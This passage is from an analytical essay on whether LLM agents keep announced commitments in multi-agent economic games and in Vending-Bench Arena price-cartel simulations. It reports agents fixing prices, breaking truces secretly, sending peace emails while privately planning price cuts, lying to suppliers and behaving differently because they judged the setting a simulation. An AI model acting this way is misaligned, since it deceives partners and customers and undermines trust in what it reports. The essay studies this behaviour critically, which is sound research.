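| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 83% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 0% |

In the pool game, every breach was a contribution smaller than the one announced. Four models broke nearly all the announcements they could gain by breaking, while DeepSeek-v3.2 kept about three-quarters of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B broke their announcements at the same overall rate but behaved very differently when they could gain from a breach.

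A general willingness to cooperate doesn't explain why some models kept announcements when breaking them would have earned more. The best action was the same whatever announcement the experimenters had assigned, so an agent that liked to contribute would have given the same amount each time. Qwen3-30B gave exactly the number of tokens in its assigned announcement, from 0 to 5. It may have been keeping its word, or it may have repeated a number from its prompt, as small models sometimes do. It didn't generally keep announcements, since it broke at least 75% of them in the El Farol game.

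When a win-win breach was available, the models made one 73% of the time, compared with 38% for selfish breaches. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are less willing to gain at the expense of others. But the 38% figure appears to include the effort game, where an agent that could profit from a selfish breach can earn more from a win-win one. In the pool game, where every profitable breach hurts the other players, the models still broke about two-thirds of the announcements they could profit from breaking.

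GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 breaches and rated how far each showed awareness of breaking an announcement. In about half of the breaches, the reasoning never mentioned the announcement, from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. This is weak evidence about awareness because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning. The recorded reasoning also does not always match the recorded action. In one published example, Qwen3-30B reasons that catching any fish would break its promise to catch none and concludes that 0 is best, but its recorded action is 5. The reasoning may have come from one of the five answers and the action from the vote among them.

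A bigger problem is that the models had made no promise. They received an announcement somebody else had written and were told it was theirs. Shi and colleagues chose this design so that every model would face the same choices. Otherwise, differences in what the models announced would affect how often they broke their announcements. The researchers add that models that break assigned commitments would probably break their own too.

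In Vanberg's experiment, people kept their own promises more often than promises someone else had made to their partner. A model might likewise ignore an announcement assigned to it but keep one it wrote itself. The single-round study is therefore better evidence about whether an announcement in the prompt influences a model than about whether the model keeps promises.

### Ten rounds with the agents' own announcements

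In *When Agents Lie*, each agent made a private plan, wrote its own announcement, and then chose an action. Groups of five agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama-4-Maverick played the same six games for ten rounds.

After each round, the agents saw everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs. Each agent then gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 and a short comment, and these notes went into its prompt for the next round. The prompts instructed agents to maximize their outcome but never included the number of rounds. The first-round prompts didn't mention a second round, so an agent had no reason yet to protect its reputation.

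In that first round, the agents broke 70% of their announcements on average across models and games. This supports Shi and colleagues' prediction that models would also break their own commitments, though the two studies used different models. The table gives the average breach rate over ten rounds, followed by the rates in the first and last rounds.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
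|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (90 to 92) | 27% (100 to 21) | 98% (96 to 98) |
| El Farol | 49% (46 to 43) | 37% (39 to 27) | 99% (100 to 99) |
| Shared lake | 74% (86 to 71) | 54% (95 to 41) | 10% (31 to 7) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (10 to 33) | 62% (60 to 58) | 66% (98 to 70) |
| Shared pool | 26% (97 to 5) | 20% (100 to 8) | 88% (89 to 90) |
| Shared effort | 15% (57 to 11) | 0% (0 to 0) | 25% (72 to 10) |

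No model is honest or dishonest in every game. Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in the effort game, where breaking one would have lost it money. Each player earns $3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $2 times its own effort. All the Claude agents announced and chose an effort of 5, so each earned $5. An agent that dropped to 4 would have earned only $4. Claude's record here therefore gives no reason to expect it to keep a promise when breaking it would earn more.

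### Breaches that paid and breaches that did not

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish is worth $10 to a diner and costs $8, while the cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Ordering the expensive dish gives a diner $5 more enjoyment and adds $1.20 to every diner's share, so the diner who orders it gains $3.80 whatever the others order.

GPT-5.2's agents announced the cheap dish nearly every time but ordered the expensive one, and they didn't believe each other's announcements. They gave each other an average trust score of 1.17, where 1 means that an agent will definitely defect or lie. They still made the same announcement round after round, probably because doing so had no downside.

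The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, which is the generous kind of breach mentioned earlier. If one agent had kept its announcement while the others ordered the cheap dish, it would have earned $6.80 instead of $3.

In the El Farol game, each of five agents chooses whether to go to a bar or stay home. Those who go earn $10 each if at most two go, and lose $5 each if three or more do. Staying home earns nothing. Announcing "I'm going" makes sense if it keeps the others away, but every agent has the same reason to announce it. If all five do, an agent that believes the other four should break its own commitment and stay home.

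The Llama agents' payoffs were almost exactly zero in every round, which means that nearly all of them announced that they would go and then stayed home. An agent that had gone as announced would have been alone at the bar and earned $10. Breach rates exceeded 90% in three combinations of model and game, but breaking an announcement was profitable in only one of them, GPT-5.2 in the Diner's Dilemma.

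In the Volunteer's Dilemma, agents also hurt themselves by breaking their announcements. A volunteer gets nothing and the others get $1 each, but everybody loses $5 if no one volunteers. In the first round, nearly all the Llama agents announced that they would volunteer, but none did. They broke 98% of their announcements, and each lost $5.

### How many breaches were planned

In the three combinations with the highest rates, agents had privately planned more than 90% of their breaches. The average across all models and games was about 79%. GPT-5.2 agents had planned far fewer of theirs in some games, with only about a third in the El Farol game and 4.5% in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Shi and colleagues' conference abstract, however, lists GPT-5.2 in El Farol among the cases above 96%. In these games, the GPT-5.2 agents seem to have changed their minds after reading the other announcements.

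The design may have raised the share of planned breaches. When an agent chose its final action, the prompt displayed its private plan next to its public announcement, which made the plan easy to follow. Agents might have acted differently without the plan in the prompt. Even with it there, they didn't always follow it. In the El Farol game, Claude planned to break its announcement but then kept it in 22% of cases.

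Llama's generous breaches in the Diner's Dilemma were almost all planned, so a planned breach need not be an attempt to profit.

### Fewer breaches over time, but often fewer promises

Averaged over models and games, breach rates fell from 70% in the first round to 50% in the second, once agents had seen one round of results, and were 44% in the tenth. The clearest increase was for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where the rate rose from 10% to 38% by the sixth round and then stayed at about a third. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to let others volunteer.

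Agents can lower their breach rate by announcing what they were going to do anyway, as the Claude agents did in the Diner's Dilemma. They ordered the expensive dish throughout and earned about $2 in every round, but the share of announcements they broke fell from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second because they stopped promising to order the cheap dish. The other agents began to trust them more because they were open about ordering the expensive one.

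The two models' breach rates fell similarly in the pool game, but for different reasons. If nobody contributes, each agent ends with 5 tokens, and every token of average contribution raises the average payoff by half a token. GPT-5.2's agents averaged 5.03 tokens in the last round, so they were contributing almost nothing, and they mostly announced this. Claude's agents went from an average of 5.00 in the first round to 6.07 in the last, which implies an average contribution of about 2.1 tokens. They broke only 8% of their announcements in that round, and those breaches account for at most 0.4 of the 2.1 tokens. The rest came from agents that had announced a contribution and made it.

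This is the best example in the two studies of agents keeping their own commitments when breaking them would have earned more. An agent that contributed 2.1 tokens could have gained about 1.5 tokens that round by contributing nothing. But Shi and colleagues didn't run the game without announcements, so Claude's agents might have settled on the same contributions without them, just by watching what the others did.

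### Groups that mix models

The results so far come from groups in which every agent ran the same model. Shi and colleagues also placed one or two agents running one model in a group running another. In Diner's Dilemma groups that mixed GPT-5.2 and Claude, every agent ordered the expensive dish and earned $2. At first the agents announced the cheap dish, but by the fourth round both models truthfully announced the expensive one.

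A lone Llama agent that announced first earned $0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, who earned $2.37 each, and $0.02 among four Claude agents, who earned $2.62 each. The gaps appeared in the first round, before any agent could have learned from earlier play, and lasted through all ten. They widened when the Llama agent announced last, after reading the other announcements. A lone Claude agent that announced first among four Llama agents earned $5.99 a round, about $4 more than each of them.

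Shi and colleagues report a largest gap of 5.00 points in their conference abstract. In their full results, the largest gap in the Diner's Dilemma is 4.49, between a GPT-5.2 agent that announced last and the four Llama agents playing with it. The El Farol game has a gap of 8.51, although they describe the gaps in that game as below 0.40 in the paper's discussion. The 8.51 gap did not harm the Llama agents, which announced that they would go but stayed home, as they did when playing among themselves. The single Claude agent usually went and collected its $10. Once others have noticed the pattern, agents that always do the opposite of what they announce are as predictable as honest ones.

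Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to differences in how the models interpret announcements. On their account, Llama acts as if an announcement were binding and adjusts its choice to it, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk. If so, two firms' agents could interpret the same announcement differently, and the firm whose agent treated it as binding would lose.

The detailed results fit this explanation poorly. The payoffs imply that the lone Llama agent, which announced first, ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. The GPT-5.2 agents broke 79% of their announcements, usually by announcing the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one. The Claude agents broke only 14%, so they usually announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Llama therefore cooperated more with the agents that usually announced they would not cooperate.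 When it played with other Llamas, it ordered the cheap dish even though they had all announced the expensive one.

The Llama agent's notes don't suggest misplaced trust in GPT-5.2 either. Over the first five rounds, it gave the GPT-5.2 agents an average score of 1.2 out of 5 when it announced first. A simpler explanation is that Llama is more likely than the other two models to order the cheap dish, and that the announcements have little effect on its choice.

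The gap also reversed in one arrangement, with two Llamas and three GPT-5.2 agents. Shi and colleagues report payoffs of $4.38 for each Llama and $1.53 for the others, but don't discuss the reversal. These results can still warn firms that an agent that does well among copies of itself may lose badly against a different model, and that ten rounds may not be enough for it to adjust.

### Messages that make play steadier

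Messages can also affect behavior without anyone keeping a promise. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma without knowing how long it would last. In one version, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every move. The researchers told the agents that messages were not binding and that they should treat the other player's messages with caution.

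For each model, Lore and Heydari ran 100 games with and without messages in each of six settings, including a business setting and a neutral one. They calculated the share of agents that cooperated in each round, drew a smooth curve through the ten values and measured how far the values typically lay from it. With Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B in the neutral setting, this distance fell from 37 percentage points without messages to 6 with them. The drop was smaller for Falcon 3 7B, and in three of its six settings it was too small to distinguish from chance.

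Each average covers about 200 agents, so independent random choices would mostly have cancelled out. Swings of 37 points mean that Qwen agents in separate games were switching between cooperation and defection in the same rounds. The messages seem to have stopped this, though the extra text and the warning could have done so whatever the messages contained.

Stable play doesn't show that agents keep their promises. Two agents that promise to cooperate in every round and always defect would get a perfect stability score, and GPT-5.2's agents came close to this in the Diner's Dilemma. Agents would look unstable if they switched moves, even if they truthfully announced each switch. Measuring promise-keeping in these games would require comparing every message with the move that followed it.

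### What these results mean for the three views

Claude cooperated in the shared-pool game but not in the Diner's Dilemma, which fits the view that repetition makes agreements hold, because the Diner's Dilemma requires more patience. By the formula in the section on that view, an agreement to contribute to the pool can last if the discount factor is at least 0.58. The threshold is 0.79 in the Diner's Dilemma, where the gain from one expensive order is larger relative to the later loss. GPT-5.2, however, cooperated in neither game, and Llama cooperated in the Diner's Dilemma without promising to. Ten rounds made cooperation possible in these games, but only some models cooperated.

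The view that unenforced promises are empty fits GPT-5-mini in the single-round games and GPT-5.2 in the Diner's Dilemma very well. It fits DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less well. In a one-round pool game, both kept many announcements that lowered their own payoff, although they had no reputation to protect and had not written the announcements themselves.

The view that keeping commitments depends on the model and its instructions fits best, since models given the same payoffs and prompts behaved so differently. A stricter form of this view, which treats a model as if breaking its word subtracted a fixed amount from its payoff, fits less well. It can explain why an agent passes up a small gain, but not why Llama gave up $3.80 to do something other than what it had announced. Llama seems to prefer cooperation regardless of what it promised, and a test would have to measure that preference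 separately from any reluctance to break promises. The role of instructions is also unclear, because in both studies by Shi and colleagues every agent was told to maximize its payoff and none was asked to be honest.

Neither study isolates how the gain from breaking an announcement affects whether agents break it, because the games also differ in the number of actions and in whether the players' interests conflict. In the single-round pool game with five players, breaking an announcement of 1 token gains 0.7 and breaking an announcement of 5 gains 3.5. The published rates average over these cases, but a new analysis of the same answers could show whether agents break announcements more often when they gain more by doing so.

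Measuring the effect of the time horizon would require new experiments in which the same agents play the same game under three conditions: they are told it lasts one round, told it lasts ten rounds, or not told when it ends. If agents do what they announce only to protect future profits, they should break their commitments most often in the one-round game and in the last round of the ten-round game.

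Self-made promises need a similar comparison. An experimenter could record the announcements a model writes for itself, then assign them to fresh copies of that model in the same game. Any difference in breach rates would come from having made the promise. These announcements would still be one-sided statements of intent. An agent that negotiates a price floor asks its rivals for something in return, and they accept. That agreement may give the agent more reason to keep its word, or it may make breaking it more profitable.

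## Whether price agreements reached in conversation last

Agents in Vending-Bench Arena bargain over prices, whereas those in the announcement games asked for nothing in return for what they announced. One agent proposes a price floor by email, the others accept or refuse, and all of them then compete for the rest of a simulated year. This is closer to how real sellers form a cartel, but the results are harder to interpret because Andon Labs built the benchmark to test whether a model can run a business for a year, not to isolate the effect of a promise.

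### Three machines on one street

In the July 2026 games, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each ran a machine on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. According to Inc. Russia, the agents knew they were writing to other AIs, but each used a human pseudonym and none knew which model was behind which name. A seller could earn a reputation under its name within a game but couldn't carry it into the next.

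Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that customers in the arena almost always pick the cheapest option. A seller that keeps to an agreed price will therefore sell very little if a competitor charges slightly less.

The agents' goal is a high final balance. Readers discussing the results of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, quoted a prompt instruction to do whatever it takes to maximize that balance. TechRepublic instead describes the goal as making more money than the other models.

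An agent whose goal is to beat its rivals has less reason to keep an agreement than one whose goal is a large balance. In the two-price market, two sellers who both charge $2.50 earn the same amount that week, while a seller that cuts its price alone earns $100 more than the other. For a seller trying only to beat the other, cutting is therefore the best choice every week, however long the game lasts, and an agreement is useful only for misleading the rival. With three sellers, two could still cooperate to get ahead of the third. Scoring each agent on its own balance allows agreements that benefit everyone, but a model may still try to beat the others if it infers that agents may be ranked.

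TechRepublic reports that every complaint to the management received the same automatic reply: "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon." Nobody acted on the complaints, but the agents couldn't have known this in advance. In an earlier game, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected a plan to raise prices with a rival as "probably against the rules". So an agent might have treated enforcement as a risk, at least until its first few complaints led to nothing.

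### How the July agreements broke down

The first agreement was Sol's $2.15 floor, which Sol immediately broke by charging $2.14. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarized an English-language news story about the games, adds that Opus accused Sol of manipulation but did not report it. When Opus matched the price the next day, Sol complained to management and demanded that it intervene, fine Opus or disqualify it.

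Matching the price cut was a weak response, since by the earlier calculation the seller that cut first still stays ahead for about four months. The accusation resembles the scolding that seemed to deter cheating among the students in Cooper and Kühn's experiment. If Sol saw the accusation, it had no visible effect. Sol's next reported step was to ask for a penalty against Opus for charging the same price as Sol.

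Opus then proposed that each seller stock different products. Miranda (2026), in *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir*, writes that Opus reasoned that such a split would involve no anticompetitive agreement. Cheating on a split also takes longer than cutting a price, because a seller entering a rival's product line has to find a supplier, order the goods and wait for delivery. But a seller with a product line to itself can charge more, which gives rivals more reason to enter it. It would be useful to know whether splits outlasted price floors in these games.

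According to TechFeed, Opus rejected another proposed price floor because it might violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Opus later offered by email to end a price war while planning in its private reasoning to keep cutting prices on its most profitable products. Miranda reports that the email's subject line called for an end to the price war.

In another game, Opus promised Kimi that a truce would last all year. It broke the truce after 12 days without telling Kimi, and admitted this a week later. Opus may have changed its mind, since nothing in Miranda's account shows that it planned to break the truce from the start.

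TechFeed reports that Kimi faced low prices from both rivals while Opus kept quiet. The truce may have been worth little to Opus by then if Sol was never part of it. For example, if Sol was selling at $2.10 while Opus and Kimi held $2.15, nearly all customers would have gone to Sol, and Opus would have gained by dropping to $2.10 whatever it had promised.

That could explain the price cut, but not why Opus didn't tell Kimi about it. Bottles cost $1.50, so three sellers at $2.10 would each earn a third of the 60-cent margin, or 20 cents per unit of the market's daily demand. If Kimi stays at $2.15 because it believes the truce still holds, Opus and Sol share the market and earn 30 cents each. On these numbers, not telling Kimi raises Opus's profit by half for as long as the deception lasts. If Opus had merely decided that the truce no longer made sense, it could have written to say so.

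### A discount that depends on the retail price

Opus also started selling goods wholesale to its rivals. It offered them bulk discounts if they kept to retail prices that suited Opus, and threatened a price war if they refused. According to Miranda, Sol rejected these terms and repeatedly reported Opus to management.

A conditional discount, unlike a promise, changes what the buyer earns. Suppose three sellers agree on a floor of $2.15, ordinary suppliers charge $1.50 a bottle, and Opus supplies one rival at $1.30 for as long as it respects the floor. With the market split equally, the rival earns a third of the 85-cent margin, or 28.3 cents per unit of the market's daily demand. If it cuts its price to $2.14, it takes the whole market and earns 84 cents per unit on the first day, using its remaining discounted stock. After that it pays $1.50 again, the others match its price, and it earns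 21.3 cents per unit each day.

The rival gains about 56 cents on the day it cuts its price and loses 7 cents on every later day, so it is worse off after eight days. Without the discount, it would be worse off only after 127 days. A modest discount therefore protects the price floor far better than a threat to match the cut. But the discount restrains only the buyer. Opus could still go below $2.15 itself, and its rival would then have to give up either the discount or its customers.

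### Breaches per day of truce

Opus breached truces 11 times, Sol twice and Kimi once, but none of the published accounts of the six games includes the number of truces each model made. Dividing breaches by the number of days a model had a truce in force would give a better breach rate than dividing by the number of truces, because longer truces give more opportunities to cheat. For example, a model with one breach in 20 days of truce would have a rate of five per hundred days, making it much less reliable than a model with 11 breaches in 600 days, whose rate would be 1.8.

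A count of breaches can also make a seller look more loyal than it is, because once one seller breaks a truce, the other can no longer break it. Suppose two sellers make 12 truces with each other, and on each day of a truce the first has a 1-in-10 chance of breaking it and the second a 1-in-110 chance. The first will typically break 11 of the 12 truces and the second only one. The second then looks trustworthy, but even with a perfectly loyal partner it would keep a year-long truce only about 4% of the time. Kimi's single breach may mean that it was loyal, or that others usually cheated first.

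Inc. Russia, Miranda and TechRepublic all repeat Andon Labs' count of broken truces without explaining what qualified as one. The count could combine planned breaches, changes of mind and replies to a rival's breach. Opus's move to $2.14 was such a reply, and Sol evidently treated it as an offense.

Some breaches may also come from forgetting. When a long run fills a model's context window, the model compacts its history, replacing older messages with a summary. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning at its highest effort setting as at a lower one, and compacted more than twice as often. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes. An agreement can be left out of a summary or a rewritten document, or be overlooked among the notes. The effort setting could therefore affect how long agreements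 last even if the model is just as willing to keep them.

### The balances

Opus's record profit of $11,182 is its average over five runs on its own, where it had no rivals to make agreements with. Several press reports nevertheless connect the figure with Opus's conduct. TechRepublic gives it as the result of "competitive vending machine operation", and Miranda writes that Opus crushed its competitors with it.

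In the July arena games, according to TechFeed, Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus second with about $7,000 and Kimi third with about $3,200. These figures are third-hand, though TechRepublic also reports that Sol won. Opus broke more than five times as many truces as Sol and finished slightly behind it. The gap of about $400 is much smaller than the variation in Opus's solo results, which Andon Labs gives as plus or minus $2,094, so it doesn't show whether breaking truces helped or hurt Opus.

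Kimi's low balance is more likely due to weaker management of the business than to its trust in Opus, since Kimi is not among the ten best models in Andon Labs' solo ranking. To measure how much the broken truce cost Kimi, one would have to compare its profit with its profit in a copy of the game in which Opus kept its promise.

The balances also give a rough idea of whether the agreements raised profits. In the July arena, Opus and Sol together earned about 69% of their combined solo averages. In September, three newer models that made no price agreements earned 78% of theirs. If the July agreements had kept prices high for long, July's percentage would probably have been higher than September's. The comparison is loose because different models took part, but it is consistent with agreements that broke down too quickly to make much money.

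### Models before and after Opus 5

Andon Labs has run the arena with a series of models, and their behavior has changed a great deal within a few months.

| Games reported | Sellers | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 organized a cartel, and all three rivals joined |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 made every proposal; Opus 4.8 accepted invitations; GPT-5.5 never did |
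| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

Claude World, a fan site, reports that the four sellers in the Opus 4.6 cartel agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Opus 4.6 celebrated with the words "My pricing coordination worked!" when its rivals had only agreed to the prices. Sol's partners had also agreed in July, but that agreement failed at once.

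The best evidence of an agreement that held comes from Opus 4.8. In one game it accepted a proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. A few steps later it wrote that it had confirmed the collusion with both of the other parties and that "the collusion held perfectly". But a few steps might be less than a day of trading if the arena runs at a similar pace to solo runs, which average about 8 to 16 messages per simulated day. A report made so soon is weak evidence that the agreement lasted.

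Opus 4.8 also often threatened a price war against sellers that departed from an agreed price, as the theory of repeated games recommends. In one email, it told a rival called Eastport that Opus 4.8 and a third seller had deeper reserves and that Eastport "would bleed out first". The threat of bankruptcy was not very strong. In the solo version, an agent fails only if it can't pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row, so a seller with $500 and no customers could last more than 250 days. If the arena has the same rule, the real threat was months without profit, which might still deter a price cut.

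In June, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 finished last although it had started all the cartels, behind GPT-5.5, which joined none. Self-interest alone could explain a refusal to join. When customers choose the cheapest seller, a seller does best by staying out of the cartel and charging slightly less than its members have agreed to charge, and an outsider breaks no promise by undercutting them.

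Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and the share in which it tried to coordinate was more than twice as high, so it sent more than 12 times as many coordination emails. A model that proposes more agreements has more opportunities to break one, even if it is no less likely to keep each agreement.

### The September games

In the September games, by contrast, Andon Labs reports that none of the three models colluded. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for xAI's Grok 4.7.

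Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 did so in none of its four. Chance is a poor explanation for this difference. If both models had been equally inclined to collude, there would be a 1 in 210 chance that all six games with cartels were Opus 5's. The rivals also changed between July and September, though, so they might account for part of the difference. Opus 5 first encountered a price floor in an email from Sol, and Opus 5.5 may never have received a similar offer.

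A model that refuses to join a cartel may still break its word to others. GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw from sale, and kept goods for which suppliers had never charged it. Opus 5.5 misled suppliers about terms they had agreed. It also multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. Grok 4.7 lied to rivals as well as suppliers. These incidents give little reason to think the September models would have kept a cartel agreement.

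### Whether promise-keeping is a stable trait

The Claude models' willingness to collude has changed from one version to the next. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors. Fable 5 then proposed cartels more than any other model in its games, Opus 5 took part in a cartel in every game, and Opus 5.5 took part in none. A firm that used Opus 5's record to predict Opus 5.5's behavior would have been wrong, and it could be wrong about the next version too.

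The same model can also behave differently in different games. GPT-5.5 accepted no cartel invitations in its games against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. But after first testing GPT-5.5 in the arena, Andon Labs reported that the model had participated in price cartels, and that this was the only worrying behavior it had found. The developer hadn't released a new version in between, so the difference must come from the rivals, chance, or how Andon Labs ran and interpreted the games.

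Within a single set of games, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor, broke it, asked management to punish another seller for matching its price, and later reported Opus for trying to dictate retail prices. No simple preference for or against collusion explains all of this. An agent that tries whatever might raise its balance at the moment could behave this way, but that description would fit almost any conduct, so it can't be used to predict what Sol would do next.

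A low rate of deception in other tests may not carry over to price negotiations. TechFeed reports that Anthropic released Opus 5 a few days before the press covered the July games, and said the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. That finding and the arena results could both be correct, because Anthropic's audits covered a range of standard situations, while the arena combined a profit target, rivals and an inactive management. A firm that wants to know whether its agent will keep a truce should therefore test that directly.

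Andon Labs says that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, never lied in its tests. Astra also has the highest solo balance of any model, at about $15,500, so an agent can do very well in this business without lying. But being honest with suppliers is different from keeping a price floor when a rival is about to undercut it, and Astra's solo record doesn't show whether it would do that.

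### Few games and large differences

According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs' researchers caution that the results are individual observations and don't allow confident comparisons of the models' reliability. Ten games are too few to rank Opus, Sol and Kimi by trustworthiness, but a change from always colluding to never colluding is convincing even over ten games, as long as one remembers that the opponents changed too.

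In a set of internal business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Even if both models formed cartels equally often, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in ten.

The published examples show what these agents can do, but they probably make price agreements look shorter-lived than they are, because the best-known episodes are the most striking ones. A seller that breaks a year-long truce after 12 days attracts more attention than a price floor that holds from May to December.

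### Agents that know it is a simulation

The agents often know that they are in a simulation, as Andon Labs acknowledges. Opus 4.8 reasoned that "Price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim" and went ahead with it. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment to customers because the customers were part of the simulation. An agent that thinks nobody is being harmed may treat a truce as a move in a game. People who play the board game Diplomacy often break alliances, but their friends still trust them to keep commitments outside the game, such as repaying a loan.

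Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that people usually understand the difference between a game and real life, but that nobody has shown that current models do. This uncertainty is a good reason not to dismiss the results, but it isn't evidence that a model would act the same way with a real business.

An agent could also behave better because it knows it is in a simulation. Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about what punishment the designers might have programmed. Andon Labs concluded that its refusals came more from fear of consequences than from ethics, and contrasted it with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote that integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. If Opus 5.5 rejected collusion thirty times because it suspected a test, it might still collude in a market where it expects no one to check.

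One run of Fable 5 shows how hard it is to infer an agent's motives from its reasoning. When no deal was at stake, the model described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", so it had not settled on the view that nothing in a simulation counts. Later, when falling prices were hurting its profit, it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". A person under pressure might also look for a way around a principle, which makes it harder to attribute the behavior entirely to the artificial setting.

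One possible remedy is to test agents in real businesses. Latent Space, introducing an interview with Andon Labs about its AI-run shop, argues that nobody knows what a model can do until it has real stock, money, customers and competitors. A real shop would show whether an agent would lie to suppliers who stand to lose real money. It would be much less suitable for testing cartels, because a researcher can't responsibly let several agents fix the prices that real customers pay.

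### The instruction and the evaluator

An agent might break its promises because it was told to do whatever it takes. Employees given that order also cut corners. In the Manager Coercion Benchmark, cited by TechRepublic, a clear instruction against coercion reduced the most extreme behavior in all the models tested. Telling vending agents to honor their agreements might have a similar effect, though an employer would not normally ask them to keep a price-fixing agreement.

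But the instruction can't be the whole explanation. If Andon Labs used the same wording in July and September, as one would expect of a benchmark, then Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 responded to it in opposite ways on cartels. At most, the wording permits behavior that only some models engage in.

Andon Labs also has a commercial interest in the results. According to TechFeed, it sells evaluations of agents to AI developers, and part of its appeal is that it can find problems that standard audits miss. Futurism notes that it worked with Anthropic on an earlier vending project. The company designs the games, picks the quotations and decides what counts as a breach. It may benefit from reporting problems, but a firm that depends on developers may also not want to embarrass them, and it did report that three new models refrained from collusion. Outsiders could check its count of breaches if Andon Labs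 published every agreement with its date, its terms and the prices that followed.

### Separating the agreement from the market

An experimenter could answer several of these questions at modest cost with a more controlled version of the arena. They could copy a game on the day the sellers agree on a floor, as Tran and Yu copied their markets, then delete the agreement from every agent's history and notes in the copy while leaving the prices as they are. If prices fall sooner in the copy than in the original, the agreement helped keep them up.

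To measure how long agreements last, the experimenter would also need to account for those still unbroken when the game ends. An agreement made in November and still in force on the last day, a few weeks later, might have failed in January. Leaving it out would make agreements look too fragile, and counting it as kept would make them look too durable. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are alive when a study closes, and they solve it by counting the time each patient was observed. The experimenter could likewise count the days each agreement was in force, whether or not someone later broke it.

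The experimenter should also vary the number of sellers in the agreement. A truce between two of three sellers may fail because the third undercuts them both, even if neither would have cheated the other. If two-party truces last much longer without the third seller, the agents' dishonesty is a smaller part of the problem than the July games suggest.

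## When an agent's word can be relied on without an enforcer

The vending agents' only reason to keep a truce was the prospect of competing with each other for the rest of the year. A firm that wants to depend on another firm's agent can look for further assurance. The agent may have a reputation to lose with other partners, it may run on a program that shows in advance what it will do, or an outsider may make the deal binding. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues tested several such arrangements on the same models and games, so their results give a rough idea of how much each one adds.

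### Four games under different rules

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 point or put it into a pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among all three.

In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Each player therefore scores most by naming one less than the other, until both name 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 10 points if the first invests and the second shares. A selfish second player never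 shares, so a selfish first player doesn't invest, and each gets 4.

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o and the small Qwen3-30B. They prompted each model to maximize its own points, ran nearly every combination of models three times, and collected more than 50,000 decisions. The results concern cooperation rather than promise-keeping, because the agents could not send each other promises.

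The table gives the average payoff on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, this equals the share of cooperative moves. In the trust game, it equals the share of cases in which the first player invested, whether or not the second shared.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
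| One round, no help | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, also former partners' records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

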